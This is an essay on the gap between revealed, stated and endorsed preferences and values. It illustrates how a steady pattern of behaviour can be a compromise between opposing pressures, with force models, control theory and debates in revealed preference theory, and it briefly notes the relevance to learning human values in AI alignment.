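# Revealed and endorsed preferences: when steady behaviour is a compromise and not a value

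## What people do, what they say they want, and what they endorse

A revealed preference is the ranking of options that a person's choices imply. An endorsed preference is one that the person, on reflection, approves of having and acting on. The two usually agree, but they can differ for years without the person's behaviour looking odd. This happens most easily when the behaviour is steady only because the person's opposing wishes balance each other.

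Suppose a woman has visited her parents four times a month for years. She believes she owes them her company, and this sense of duty pulls her towards going more often, while her resentment of the long drive and the remarks about her job pulls her towards going less. She feels guilty if she skips a week and is short-tempered for days if she adds a visit, so she keeps returning to four. Nobody forces her to, and with a car and free weekends she could go twice a month or eight times. Does she value visiting four times a month?

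One of her wishes is for more visits and the other is for fewer, and it is hard to find a wish for four. Her diary still suggests that she wants four, because she took four month after month when she could have had three or five.

### Four terms

A revealed preference, in the narrow sense, is the ranking that a person's choices imply, whatever lies behind it. On the standard economic account that DesRoches (2020) describes in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, a man who picks cake when he could have picked fruit reveals a preference for cake. The word "revealed" also suggests that his choice uncovers what he really wants, whatever he believed about himself. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* objects that the term assumes this before anyone has argued for it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) are similarly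 careful in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where they write that choices "supposedly" reveal preferences. The narrow sense is safer because it doesn't make that assumption.

A stated preference is what an agent says it wants or would choose, whether in a survey answer, a promise or a complaint. The woman may tell her brother that she wishes she could go more often, and tell a friend the same evening that she would love a month off. Both are stated preferences, and which one she expresses depends a good deal on who she is talking to.

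For a wish to count as an endorsed preference, the agent must also approve of having it and of acting on it. Smith (2017), in *What Do We Really Want?*, gives the example of a dieter who loves cheesecake but might want to love it less. Philosophers disagree about what this kind of approval requires and why it should carry authority. The approval may also not exist until somebody asks about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a paper on teaching AI systems through dialogue with their users, holds that people form preferences in new situations by reflecting, and rarely have finished ones ready to be extracted. The woman may never have asked herself whether she approves of her four visits, and may not know when first asked.

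A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake and uses to judge its other wishes. Theories differ on what makes something a value. On a fairly demanding account that DesRoches borrows from the philosopher Valerie Tiberius, a commitment to a value is normative, meaning that the person takes herself to have good reasons for it and lets it guide her choices. It is also affective, in that she feels positively about what she values, and stable, in that it persists across settings and survives her thinking about it. Someone who values her health in this sense does not reconsider at every meal whether it matters. A value supplies reasons for ranking one option above another, which a preference by itself does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take roughly the same view, arguing that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values.

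What people do, what they say they want and what they endorse can all differ. Stated preferences can differ from revealed ones. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines talking pretentiously about musical taste while a listener opens Stafford's Spotify account and finds that the most played artist is Taylor Swift, with 847 hours in the past year. Revealed preferences can also differ from endorsed ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a person who opens a music service at work, wanting calm music, chooses a first track and lets autoplay run. Impulse determines how long it runs, and it may run longest on music that doesn't help with the work. Stated preferences can differ from endorsed ones too, as when a dinner guest tells his host that he would love a second slice of cake, but wants neither the cake nor his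 habit of giving in to hosts. If he then eats the slice, his words and conduct agree, but both are misleading about what he endorses. A match between what people say and what they do is therefore weaker evidence of what they endorse than it seems, because the same pressure can produce both.

People's values can differ from what they do, what they say they want, and what they endorse. A nurse who cares about evenings with her children more than almost anything works nights to pay the rent. A father says he only wants his son to be happy, but judges every job the son takes by its prestige. Many endorsed preferences don't reflect a value. Someone can prefer tea to coffee in the morning, and be content with that preference on reflection, without judging the rest of their life by it.

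### One pattern, three explanations

The diary with its four visits a month fits at least three different women.

One of them has a settled taste, meaning that she wants to do exactly what she does and has no competing wish. She visits her parents four times in most months simply because she likes Sunday lunch at their house and most months have four Sundays. She feels no urge to visit a fifth time and no relief when illness cancels a visit.

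Another has made a considered trade-off. She loves her parents and would like to see more of them, but she also has two children and a job that takes up her evenings. She thought it over and settled on four as the best she could do for everybody. A considered trade-off is a middle course that the agent chose by weighing her aims and that she endorses as the best balance of them. She may still feel a pang when she drives home, but she would defend the arrangement if asked about it.

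The woman in the original example is in a compromise equilibrium, a steady pattern of behaviour that opposing wishes or pressures hold in place and that the agent does not want as an outcome. She never decided on four visits. Four is the number at which her guilt about going less balances her resentment about going more. If someone asked her what she would like, she might say that she would like to go gladly, or to go less and not feel bad about it. She would be unlikely to choose what she does now, which is to make four visits and spend half of them looking at the clock.

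People ordinarily call both of the last two cases compromises, which makes the difference between them easy to miss. The difference is whether the agent wants the resulting balance, however much conflict is involved. The mother with the demanding job may be more torn than the resentful daughter, but her conflict does not make her visits inauthentic. Most good decisions balance several aims. A person choosing a flat weighs rent against the commute, takes something in the middle, and can be wholly satisfied even though none of her wishes was for a middling flat. The motives behind a compromise equilibrium need not be bad or alien. The daughter's sense of duty may be a value she would stand by anywhere, and her resentment may rest on a fair complaint. She can endorse both and still not endorse the life they produce.

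A dispute that DesRoches recounts shows how little behaviour can reveal about whether a person endorses it. Joe is in a cafeteria and can afford either a slice of cake or a piece of fruit. The philosopher Daniel Hausman supposes that Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. In this version, Joe truly prefers the fruit, and the cake is a lapse. In the version told by Infante and colleagues, Joe also says that health matters, but he thinks that life's small pleasures matter too, and that there is a place for spontaneity as well as resolve. If both men eat cake every Friday and fruit on the other days, their behaviour is the same, but Hausman's Joe would like to change it, while the other Joe may have exactly the mixture he wants.

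In Infante and colleagues' version, Joe judges one way at the counter, with the cake in front of him, and another way at the mirror, looking at his waistline. They argue that the judgement at the mirror has no automatic priority, because the mirror also directs his attention to some things and away from others. In their view, anyone who calls the fruit Joe's true preference has to show that he reasoned badly at the counter, and later regret alone does not show this. Similarly, the daughter will probably think worse of the four visits on the motorway home than after a kind phone call from her mother, so a single expression of approval or disapproval is weaker evidence of endorsement than it seems. DesRoches proposes looking for commitments that hold up across settings and under reflection. That seems right, though it leaves open what to say about people whose reflections never settle.

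People can also start or stop endorsing a behaviour without changing it. Suppose the daughter thinks about her parents' age and her own temper and concludes that four visits a month is about right. Her compromise equilibrium has become a considered trade-off, though she visits as often as before. The reverse can happen to the busy mother. Her children grow up and her job gets easier, but she still visits four times a month because going more would be a strain and going less would need explaining. She no longer endorses the arrangement, though nobody could say in which week that changed.

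### Why steadiness settles so little

Years of the same behaviour do not by themselves show that the daughter likes the arrangement, even if we would expect her to have changed it had she really disliked it. The economist Thomas Schelling warned against a similar inference in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). An equilibrium is a state in which nothing pushes for further change, but readers of economics often suspect that an economist who calls something an equilibrium approves of it. Schelling replied that a hanged man's body is in equilibrium once it has stopped swinging, and nobody will insist that the man is all right. His milder example is a seating arrangement. Calling it an equilibrium implies only that no one person can do better by moving to another available seat, and everybody in the room may still dislike it.

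Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania report a 2009 survey in which 67% of students sat in roughly the same spot in the auditorium each day and 59% were happy with their seat. If both figures cover the same students, at least 8% of them kept returning to a seat they did not say they were happy with. That share is small, and some of those students were probably indifferent. Most people who kept their seats may well have liked them, but an observer could not have identified the ones who didn't from the habit alone.

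Schelling was writing about many people adjusting to each other, but the same logic applies to the daughter alone. Any small change from four visits immediately makes her feel worse, either guilty or resentful, so she returns to four. This explains why the pattern lasts without assuming that she likes it. "She would have changed it by now" is a poor argument because she would welcome going gladly or staying away without guilt, and she can't achieve either just by changing the number of visits.

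We would expect forty-eight visits a year from a settled taste, a considered trade-off or a compromise equilibrium, so ten more years of the same diary would do little to show which one explains the visits. Long steadiness does count against a passing whim. DesRoches treats stability as one mark of a value, but means a stable attitude, in which the person keeps caring about the thing in different settings and after thinking it over. A person can behave steadily without a stable attitude of approval.

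A change of circumstances is more informative. The post *conditional revealed preference* argues that a claim about someone's actual values should predict what she would do in substantially different situations as well as her present one, such as if she had other information or expected others to behave differently. Suppose the daughter learns that her parents find four visits tiring and would be happy with two. The woman with the settled taste would be disappointed, while the daughter in the original example might feel mostly relief.

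### What depends on the answer

An economist who measures welfare by the satisfaction of revealed preferences will count the daughter as well served as long as nothing stops her making her four visits, although she might be far better off with two visits and no guilt, or with six that she enjoyed. The daughter may also misjudge her own values. If she reads her diary as a list of them, she may conclude that she must like things as they are and stop asking what would improve them. She could also make the opposite mistake and take every strong feeling for a value. A reader commenting on the essay *We Don’t Know Our Own Values* imagines a sadist who feels good when hurting people but avoids it because he does not endorse it, and suggests that the value lies in not wanting to hurt them. People who build AI systems face the same problem, because their systems learn what people want largely from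 what people choose. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) shows one way this can go wrong. In its model, users have long sessions on a media platform but get very little out of them, and a platform that measures only engagement could easily mistake those sessions for success. AI companies now address the gap between preferences and values in their guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) calls for models that look beyond specific instructions and understand human intentions and values. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how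 its model Claude should behave, accept a user's reliance on Claude where the user would endorse it on reflection. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion.

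## How opposing pressures produce steady behaviour

A pattern of behaviour that nobody wants can last for years if opposing pressures push back against every departure from it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin developed this idea for groups in the 1940s. In his essay *Frontiers in Group Dynamics*, now part of his book *Field Theory in Social Science*, he called such a pattern a quasi-stationary equilibrium. He compared it to a river that keeps the same speed and direction while its water constantly changes.

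One of Lewin's examples is the level of racial discrimination in a town. Some white residents want to keep certain jobs for themselves, which pushes the level up. Black residents may show signs of rebellion, and some white residents think that too much discrimination is unfair, which pushes it down. The level settles where these forces are equal. If something disturbs it slightly, the stronger force pushes it back towards the old level. This holds only within a certain range. Lewin thought that revolutions typically leave that range and tend to keep going once they have overcome the initial resistance.

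Opposing forces that balance can both be weak or both be strong, so a steady level of behaviour doesn't show how much tension lies behind it. Lewin illustrated this with boys' clubs that Ronald Lippitt and Ralph White had run under different kinds of adult leader. The boys' aggression towards each other stayed at a middling level under a democratic leader, but was either very high or very low under an autocratic one. Lewin inferred that the quiet autocratic groups were under more strain than the democratic ones, because the leader's strictness both irritated the boys and stopped them from fighting. When a freer style replaced the strict one, aggression rose sharply at the first meeting. This fits his account, but he offered the case only as an illustration, and boys may get rowdy when a strict adult leaves even if they weren't especially tense before.

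Lewin's example of American war bonds is closer to the daughter and her four visits. Between April 1943 and August 1944, holders cashed in bonds at a fairly steady rate of about 1% of the total outstanding. In interviews, they gave emergencies such as sickness as reasons to cash in, and patriotism, security and a better return as reasons to hold on. Few knew the overall rate, and none of these motives was a wish to keep it at 1%. The rate rose when the war ended, which he attributed partly to weaker patriotism. He contrasted this with a worker who tries to keep pace with her team. The team's pace also results from opposing forces, but she cares about matching it, so the level has acquired a value of its own.

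### The rat in the alley

Neal Miller, an American psychologist, studied the same kind of balance in single animals. He trained hungry rats to run along an alley to food, then gave them electric shocks at the food. When he put a rat back at the start, it typically ran part of the way and stopped. Miller called this an approach-avoidance conflict, because the same place both attracts and repels the animal.

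Judson Brown measured the two tendencies separately in 1948. He put rats in a harness, stopped them near the end of the alley or far from it, and recorded how hard they pulled. Rats that had learned to expect food at the end pulled towards it, and rats that had learned to expect shock there pulled away. Both pulls were stronger near the end, but the pull away from shock weakened much more steeply with distance.

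This difference in steepness explains why a rat with both kinds of training stops partway. Far from the food, its fear is weak and hunger drives it forward, but close to the food, its fear is stronger than its hunger and it backs off. Somewhere between, the two are equally strong, and a small step in either direction makes the rat tend to return. Nothing at that spot attracts the rat. The model predicts that if Miller had moved the food and the shock a foot further along, the stopping place would have moved with them.

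The balance is stable because fear falls off more steeply than hunger with distance from the food. If hunger fell off more steeply, a rat slightly past the point where the two are equal would run on to the food, and a rat slightly short of it would retreat. Miller's account also predicts that a hungrier rat will stop nearer the food and a more frightened one further away. However, Brown measured hunger and fear in different animals, so the stopping point follows from his curves only if fear simply subtracts from hunger when one rat has both.

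Freud had earlier used "compromise formation" for a dream or symptom that partly satisfies, in disguised form, both a repressed wish and the defence against it.

### The arithmetic of four visits

The daughter's case is easier to analyse with numbers. Suppose her sense of duty pulls her towards ten visits a month and her resentment towards two. Suppose also that each pull behaves like a spring, so that its force is its strength multiplied by the distance from the number it favours. Duty has a strength of 1 and resentment a strength of 3. These figures are invented, and the spring is a simplification. If she makes x visits, the pulls cancel where

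1(10 − x) + 3(2 − x) = 0

which gives 16 − 4x = 0, so x = 4. At four visits, duty pulls upwards with a force of 6 and resentment pulls downwards with a force of 6.

If the woman with a settled taste for four visits has a taste of strength 4, it pulls her with a force of 4(4 − x), or 16 − 4x. The daughter's two pulls also add up to 16 − 4x, so the total pull on both women is the same at every number of visits.

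As a result, an observer can't tell whether a woman has one wish or two by pushing on the number of visits. If a brother's nagging adds an upward push of 2, each woman settles where 16 − 4x + 2 = 0, at four and a half visits. A push of 8 takes both to six. Varying the push for years would not help, because both women would respond identically each time.

Removing a pull gives a different result. If the daughter's resentment disappears, perhaps because her parents apologise and move nearby, only duty remains and she goes up to ten visits. If her sense of duty disappears instead, she drops to two. The woman with the settled taste has neither pull, so neither change affects her. But a busy mother who has made a considered trade-off may have love pulling her towards ten visits and her job pulling her towards two, and she will also visit more if the job ends. Her response shows that she had two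 competing aims, but not whether she endorsed the balance between them, so removing a pressure is of limited use as a practical test.

The strengths of the pulls also matter in ways that the number of visits can hide.

| Strength of duty | Strength of resentment | Visits a month | Pull in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | 4 | 60 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
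| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying both strengths by ten leaves her at four visits but raises each pull from 6 to 60. If the size of the opposing pulls is a fair measure of strain, her strain has risen tenfold. Her visits may even become more regular, because a nudge of 2 that used to move her by half a visit now moves her by a twentieth of a visit. Lewin made the same point about groups, where a given push shifts the level less if the forces around it rise more steeply. So regular behaviour can be a sign of severe conflict, although a very strong settled taste would produce it too.

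The table also shows two ways to get the daughter to make six visits. Her brother could make her feel guiltier, and if this tripled the strength of duty, the pull would be 12 in each direction. Or her parents could stop remarking on her job, and if this cut her resentment to a third, the pull would be only 4 in each direction. Lewin drew this distinction for factory managers, expecting a rise in output to bring high tension if the manager added pressure and low tension if the manager reduced whatever was holding output down. He associated high tension with fatigue, aggressiveness and emotionality, so the strain may well show outside the behaviour an observer is counting, as it does in the daughter's temper.

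Lewin's factory evidence for this is thin. One "nervous" sewing-machine operator worked at very uneven speeds and was often absent. After the factory introduced pacing cards, her output rose, her speed became steadier and her absences stopped. Lewin took this to mean that the cards had reduced the opposing forces. But he inferred the low tension from the steadiness, and stronger forces on both sides can also produce steadiness, as in the arithmetic above.

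Real motives are also less orderly than springs, because a pressure against one action can become a pressure for the next. In Lewin's work on food habits, the high price of meat deters a housewife from buying it, but once she has bought it, the same price makes her determined to serve it and not let it go to waste. The daughter's resentment of the drive might likewise turn into a reason to go if she had already paid for the train. Removing one pressure may therefore change the others.

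### Defending a level that no one set

William Powers, an American control engineer, developed a theory of behaviour that seems at first to offer a way to find out what people want. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, 2011) models an organism as many feedback systems working in parallel and in layers. Each system compares a perception with a reference level, the value at which it keeps that perception, and acts to reduce the difference. Outside influences that would change the perception are called disturbances. An article in *The Psychologist* gives the example of blood glucose. On this view, a sugary meal is a disturbance that the body counteracts, not a stimulus that causes a response.

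A controlled variable is a quantity that a system keeps near a reference level. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, uses Romeo's distance from Juliet as an example. Romeo may walk, run or climb a wall, and an observer who described only these movements would miss that he was controlling that distance.

Powers proposed a test for identifying such variables. The observer guesses what the person is controlling and applies a disturbance that ought to change it. If the variable changes about as much as it would if nobody were controlling it, the guess was wrong. If it changes much less, the observer looks for the actions that cancelled the disturbance. The observer also checks that the person can perceive the variable and that control fails when they can't. This test is better than passive observation, since a variable may stay constant only because nothing has disturbed it.

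The daughter's four visits would pass this test. When snow cancels a Sunday, she drives over on the Wednesday. When her mother talks her into an extra lunch, she finds a reason to miss the next one. In the model her only reference levels are ten and two, but an observer would conclude that she controls the number of visits with a reference level of four.

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), Powers described two conflicting systems that hold a variable at a "virtual reference level", a value between their own reference levels that looks from outside like the setting of a single system. Marken's *Conflict and Control* (1992) defines conflict as two control systems acting to keep the same perception at different reference levels. Four visits is six below the reference level for duty and two above the one for resentment, and both errors persist as long as the pattern does.

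Powers thought such conflicts did more damage than ordinary bad habits. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes his claim that conflict removes parts of the brain's organisation from action "as effectively as if they had been cut out with a knife". He also thought that better control systems produce worse conflicts, because each one reacts more forcefully to a given error. He gave the example of two people who reach opposite sides of a swinging door at the same moment. Each feels the door move the wrong way and pushes harder, and if they are equally strong, the door stays still while both tire.

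The same essay describes a version of the children's game of "hot and cold". Harry is blindfolded while John directs him to a red ball and Frank directs him to a green one on the other side of the room. If Harry walks between the balls, both callers say "warmer" until he crosses the line joining the balls, and then both say "colder". If he can't tell their voices apart and follows what he hears, he will hover around that line, where there is no ball.

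Stronger pulls made the daughter steadier in the arithmetic, but conflict can be disabling, as Powers claimed, when there is a limit on how hard each system can pull. Suppose neither duty nor resentment can exert a force above 5. Duty is then at its limit for any number of visits up to five, and resentment for any number above about 3.7. Between 3.7 and 5 the pulls cancel, so nothing brings her back to four, and a casual invitation is enough to take her to five. With strengths of 10 and 30 and the same limit, the pulls cancel from about 2.2 to 9.5 visits, so two strong systems with limited output can lose control of almost everything between their goals. A single taste for four would still correct small departures under the same limit, so small pushes could distinguish it from a compromise after all. This test works only where the opposing pulls have reached their limits, and an observer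 has no obvious way of knowing in advance whether they have.

Researchers on body weight have a similar dispute, which they have not settled even though their measurements are far better than any we have of duty or resentment. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* compares the set-point model to a car's cruise control, with the body returning weight to a fixed setting whenever it rises or falls. The settling-point model has no such setting. Someone who eats more gains weight, but a heavier body uses more energy, so the gain slows until expenditure matches intake. Speakman and Hall's *Models of body weight and fatness regulation* includes a dynamic equilibrium model in which fat only appears to be regulated around a reference point.

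Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, report no consensus on which of these models is right. Supporters of a set point cite rats that grew fat on rich food and returned to the weight of ordinary rats once they got ordinary food again. A settling point could explain this equally well, because the rats' diet had also returned to normal. In a third model, which combines the two, biology controls weight only at an upper and a lower boundary, and weight drifts freely between them, much like the daughter's undefended range. The evidence in people is even harder to interpret. In one tightly controlled feeding study, two ways of calculating energy balance gave results that differed by about 800 to 1,000 kilocalories a day.

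Even removing a pressure may not show which model is right. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide reduce appetite, and stopping them removes that restraint on eating. According to the review *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, people regain 60% of the lost weight within a year of stopping, with the average apparently levelling off below the old weight. A set point defended by the body would explain most of this regain, but the return of the old appetite would explain it equally well.

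### Balance by veto

In the spring model, the opposing wishes add up to a single net pull. Opposing wishes can also keep behaviour steady by blocking change. Suppose the daughter changes her number of visits only if the change is better for both duty and comfort. A number is better for duty the closer it is to ten, and better for comfort the closer it is to two. If she now makes four visits, she won't add a fifth, because that would be worse for comfort, and she won't drop to three, because that would be worse for duty.

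She stays at four visits because, between two and ten, every change is worse by one of the standards. She would have stayed at seven for the same reason if she had started there. The standards agree only outside this range, so if she began at twelve visits and changed the number one at a time, she would come down to ten and stop.

An agent like this has incomplete preferences, which means that it doesn't rank some options as better than, worse than or equal to each other. This differs from indifference, because if the daughter were indifferent between four visits and seven, a small bonus for seven, such as free petrol, would make her choose seven. When she leaves the two unranked, the bonus may not change her choice, since seven visits with free petrol can still be worse for her comfort than four without it.

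The two kinds of balance also respond differently to a temporary disturbance. Suppose the daughter has to visit seven times a month while her mother's broken hip heals. Afterwards, she drifts back to four visits under the spring model but stays at seven under the veto model, because going back would now be worse by the standard of duty. Under the veto model, her steady behaviour therefore mainly reflects how often she had to visit during the last emergency.

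The economist Michael Mandler defended this apparent inertia in *Status Quo Maintenance Reconsidered* (2004). A common explanation for why people cling to what they have is that owning something changes their tastes. Mandler instead proposed that their tastes stay the same but are incomplete, and that keeping the status quo protects people from trades that would leave them worse off. Someone who swapped freely between unranked options might give up seven visits with free petrol for four visits, and then give up the four for seven visits without free petrol. She would end up worse off in comfort than when she started, and no better off in duty. Someone who moves only when the new option is better can't lose in this way, because every move is an improvement.

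John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, at first argued more broadly that any system with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit behaves like a committee whose members each have a veto. He thought people might be more like such committees than like agents with one consistent goal. He had started from financial markets, where each trader can refuse a deal and the market as a whole may have no single ranking of outcomes. The committee comparison describes behaviour, so it doesn't show that a person contains separate parts. Someone may also leave options unranked because she lacks information or hasn't thought about them.

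Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together, with each able to veto a swap. Wentworth gives mushroom a score of 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. Lorell gives mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

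John and David could do better by making a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. The contract might be unfair to one of them if one kind of offer came up far more often, so they let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, and set the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences of this kind have an incentive to complete them, and so to adopt a single consistent ranking.

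The argument assumes that both parties expect the same offers and can bind themselves to a deal, and the paper lists differing beliefs as an unsolved problem. Two friends can make a binding deal, but it is much less clear how a sense of duty and a resentment could do so within one person, although some theories of weakness of will describe similar bargains between a person's present and future selves. The argument also does little for the daughter if only the number of visits can change. The friends gain from their contract because pepperoni is better than mushroom for both of them, whereas no number of visits between two and ten is better than another by both of her standards. She would need options that differ in some other way, such as shorter visits or meeting halfway.

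Meanwhile she still has to do something each weekend. In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people can choose rationally while a conflict between their values remains unresolved. On his account, an option is admissible if it is best under at least one way of weighing the values, provided the person hasn't ruled out that weighing. If several options are admissible, she may use a secondary consideration to pick one, and picking it doesn't commit her to thinking it is best.

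Suppose the daughter scores each option by the square of its distance from ten for duty and from two for comfort, with lower scores better, and hasn't ruled out any weighting of the two. Every number from two to ten is then admissible. Four is best if comfort counts three times as much as duty, but she may settle on it because it is familiar or easy to explain to her brother, even if she doesn't believe comfort deserves that much weight. The strengths of 1 and 3 in the spring model measure how hard duty and resentment pull on her, not how much she thinks each should count. If she came to believe that duty should count three times as much as comfort, eight visits would be best by her own standards, but she would go on making four unless that belief also changed how hard duty and resentment pull.

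## The case for reading preferences off behaviour

The daughter's motives are hard to establish, and an economist might ask why anyone needs to establish them. Her diary is precise and anyone can check it, whereas what she says about her visits changes with the listener. Economists who use revealed preference theory work from records like the diary for good reasons.

The American economist Paul Samuelson began the theory of revealed preference in 1938. Economists had explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that buyers got from them, but nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson wanted to do without it. An observer can record prices, incomes and purchases, so he asked what the purchases must look like if the buyer is choosing consistently.

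### Two baskets

Economists call his main condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, states it for two baskets of goods, B and C. If a shopper buys B when she could have had C, she may buy C at other prices only if B is no longer available.

Suppose B contains five loaves and three cheeses, and C contains three loaves and four cheeses. In the first week loaves and cheeses cost £2 each, so B costs £16 and C costs £14. She buys B, though she could have bought C and saved £2. In the second week a loaf costs £4 and a cheese £1, and she spends her £16 on C. This is consistent with her first choice, because B would now cost £23. But if a loaf had cost £1 and a cheese £4 in the second week, buying C would have broken the weak axiom, because C would have cost £19 and B, which she had already chosen over C, only £17.

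The weak axiom rules out only direct reversals. A shopper who chooses basket B over C, C over D, and D over B has never reversed a choice between two baskets, but no ranking fits all three choices. Later economists added stronger axioms that exclude such circles. If her purchases satisfy them, an economist can construct a utility function, a formula that scores every basket so that she always buys the highest-scoring one she can afford. The economist can then use it to predict what she will buy at new prices. The scores need not measure anything in her head. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) adds that a limited record of choices may fit several different rankings.

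The daughter would pass these tests easily. In the spring model, the same formula, −2(x − 4)², scores x visits a month for her and for the woman with a settled taste. That formula is enough for someone who only wants to predict how often the parents will have company.

Economists also have reason to trust what people buy over what they say. Stafford mentions people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal, and people who want independent bookshops in their town but buy their books online until the shops close. A shop owner who relied on what the neighbours said could go bankrupt, because people can make a good impression by saying they support a bookshop without spending any money there.

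Some economists go further and hold that a preference is just a pattern of choice. Vredenburgh quotes Ken Binmore, who calls it a fallacy to say Pandora chooses b because she prefers it. On his view, economists say she prefers b because she chooses it. This makes the inference from choice to preference very safe, since there is no hidden state to be wrong about. It also means "she makes four visits because she prefers to" no longer explains anything.

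### Beliefs and commitments

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the theory in his essay *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that people sometimes act from what he called commitment, doing what they think is right without expecting to be better off for it. Someone who campaigns against torture because the thought of it makes her feel ill may be relieving her own distress. If the thought doesn't make her feel worse, but she campaigns because she thinks torture is wrong, she is acting from commitment. An economist who treats every choice as a sign of what benefits the chooser will misread that commitment, and may misread the daughter's sense of duty too.

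Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, instead thinks economists should use "preference" for a person's total ranking, which includes her moral commitments and everything else that affects her choice apart from her beliefs and constraints. In this sense the daughter does prefer four visits, since her ranking already reflects both her duty and her resentment. But it doesn't follow that the visits are good for her. Hausman gives the example of Abigail, who may want the Republicans to win the Senate while convinced that the result won't affect her interests. He also allows that a total ranking may rest partly on whim and collapse when the person thinks about it, so she can have a ranking without endorsing it.

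Hausman's main objection to revealed preference theory is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. He borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. An observer who inferred their preferences from where they ate would be wrong about Tony, and could correct the mistake only by finding out what he believed. People also have preferences about things they can't choose. A voter's choice depends on whom she wants to win, for example, but she can't choose the winner.

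Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that economists need to know something about beliefs, but only to describe the options. Tony was choosing among the restaurants he thought were open, and Vesuvio was not one of them. Once an economist describes the options that way, Tony's preference can still be just a pattern of choice. Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent then made different choices, although they walked through the same door, so nobody can see from their behaviour what they were choosing between.

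The philosopher Lukas Beck raised a further problem in 2024. Tony has countless beliefs about the two restaurants, even about their wallpaper, and an economist needs a rule for deciding which ones belong in the description of his options. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if believing in it would change what he chooses. Beck argues that such a belief changes the choice because the person cares about the feature. Tony's belief about the wallpaper would affect his choice only if he cared what the wallpaper was like. An economist who follows the rule is therefore already using information about Tony's motives, even though the rule mentions only beliefs and choices. This seems right, though Thoma could answer that the economist only needs to know that the belief changes the choice, and can leave the reason to psychologists.

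Vredenburgh defends the theory against a different complaint, that a pattern of choice can't explain choices. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019), she argued that an explanation can work by bringing many cases under one pattern. In a later paper, she argues that behavioural preferences can also be causes, using Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods as an example. Dogs and cats live on a grid, and each animal stays where it is if a large enough share of its neighbours are its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty cell that meets this condition. When the groups are roughly equal in size, the animals end up randomly mixed if the required share is below a third and segregated if it is above. Changing the share changes the outcome, so the rule helps to explain it.

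Vredenburgh argues that such explanations can be better than psychological ones when different states of mind produce the same behaviour. The town would end up segregated whether the dogs moved out of fear, habit or affection for other dogs. This is a good reason to ignore motives when studying towns, but not when studying the daughter, because we already know how often she visits and want to know which state of mind produces the visits.

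Beck answers with another of Guala's examples. Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. An observer who considers only behaviour can discover the difference by waiting until the neighbours start to give and seeing whether Tony joins them. An observer who takes Tony's regret seriously can predict that he will. Beck does not object to Samuelson's techniques as long as economists use other evidence as well. Choices are often the best evidence of what people want, but regret is evidence too unless there is a particular reason to distrust it.

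### Heavy drinking as a taste

The American economist Bryan Caplan thinks there often is such a reason. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), he applied consumer theory to mental illness. He built on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who held that psychiatric diagnoses are moral judgements about conduct that doctors present as medical findings.

Caplan's first premise is that constraints differ from preferences. If a man doesn't own a Ferrari, it may be because he can't afford one or because he would rather spend the money on something else. Physical illness mostly works like a lack of money, by reducing what a person can do. Someone with flu can't walk at her normal speed, however much she wants to.

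Caplan's second premise is that if a change in incentives changes what someone does, the person could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. He calls this check the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If a heavy drinker stops drinking when someone points a gun at him, he was already able to stop. The same threat won't make a paralysed man walk. When the threat fails, Caplan concludes only that the person is very probably unable to comply.

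The third premise is that heavy drinkers respond to incentives much milder than a gun. Caplan cites research in which people bought less of a hard drug when its price rose, and research on treatment programmes in which a high percentage of heavy alcohol and drug users quit for a moderate payment. He concludes that alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods. Most people wouldn't give up a career or a marriage for drink, but economists don't usually call a preference irrational just because it is rare.

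Many drinkers say they want to stop, which seems to count against this conclusion. Caplan replies that expressing regret is an excellent way to avoid punishment. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* quotes his comparison of two men who have lost their families through drink. Both can go on drinking, but the one who says he was a fool gets some pity, while the one who says he likes Jack Daniels better than his wife and children gets horrified looks.

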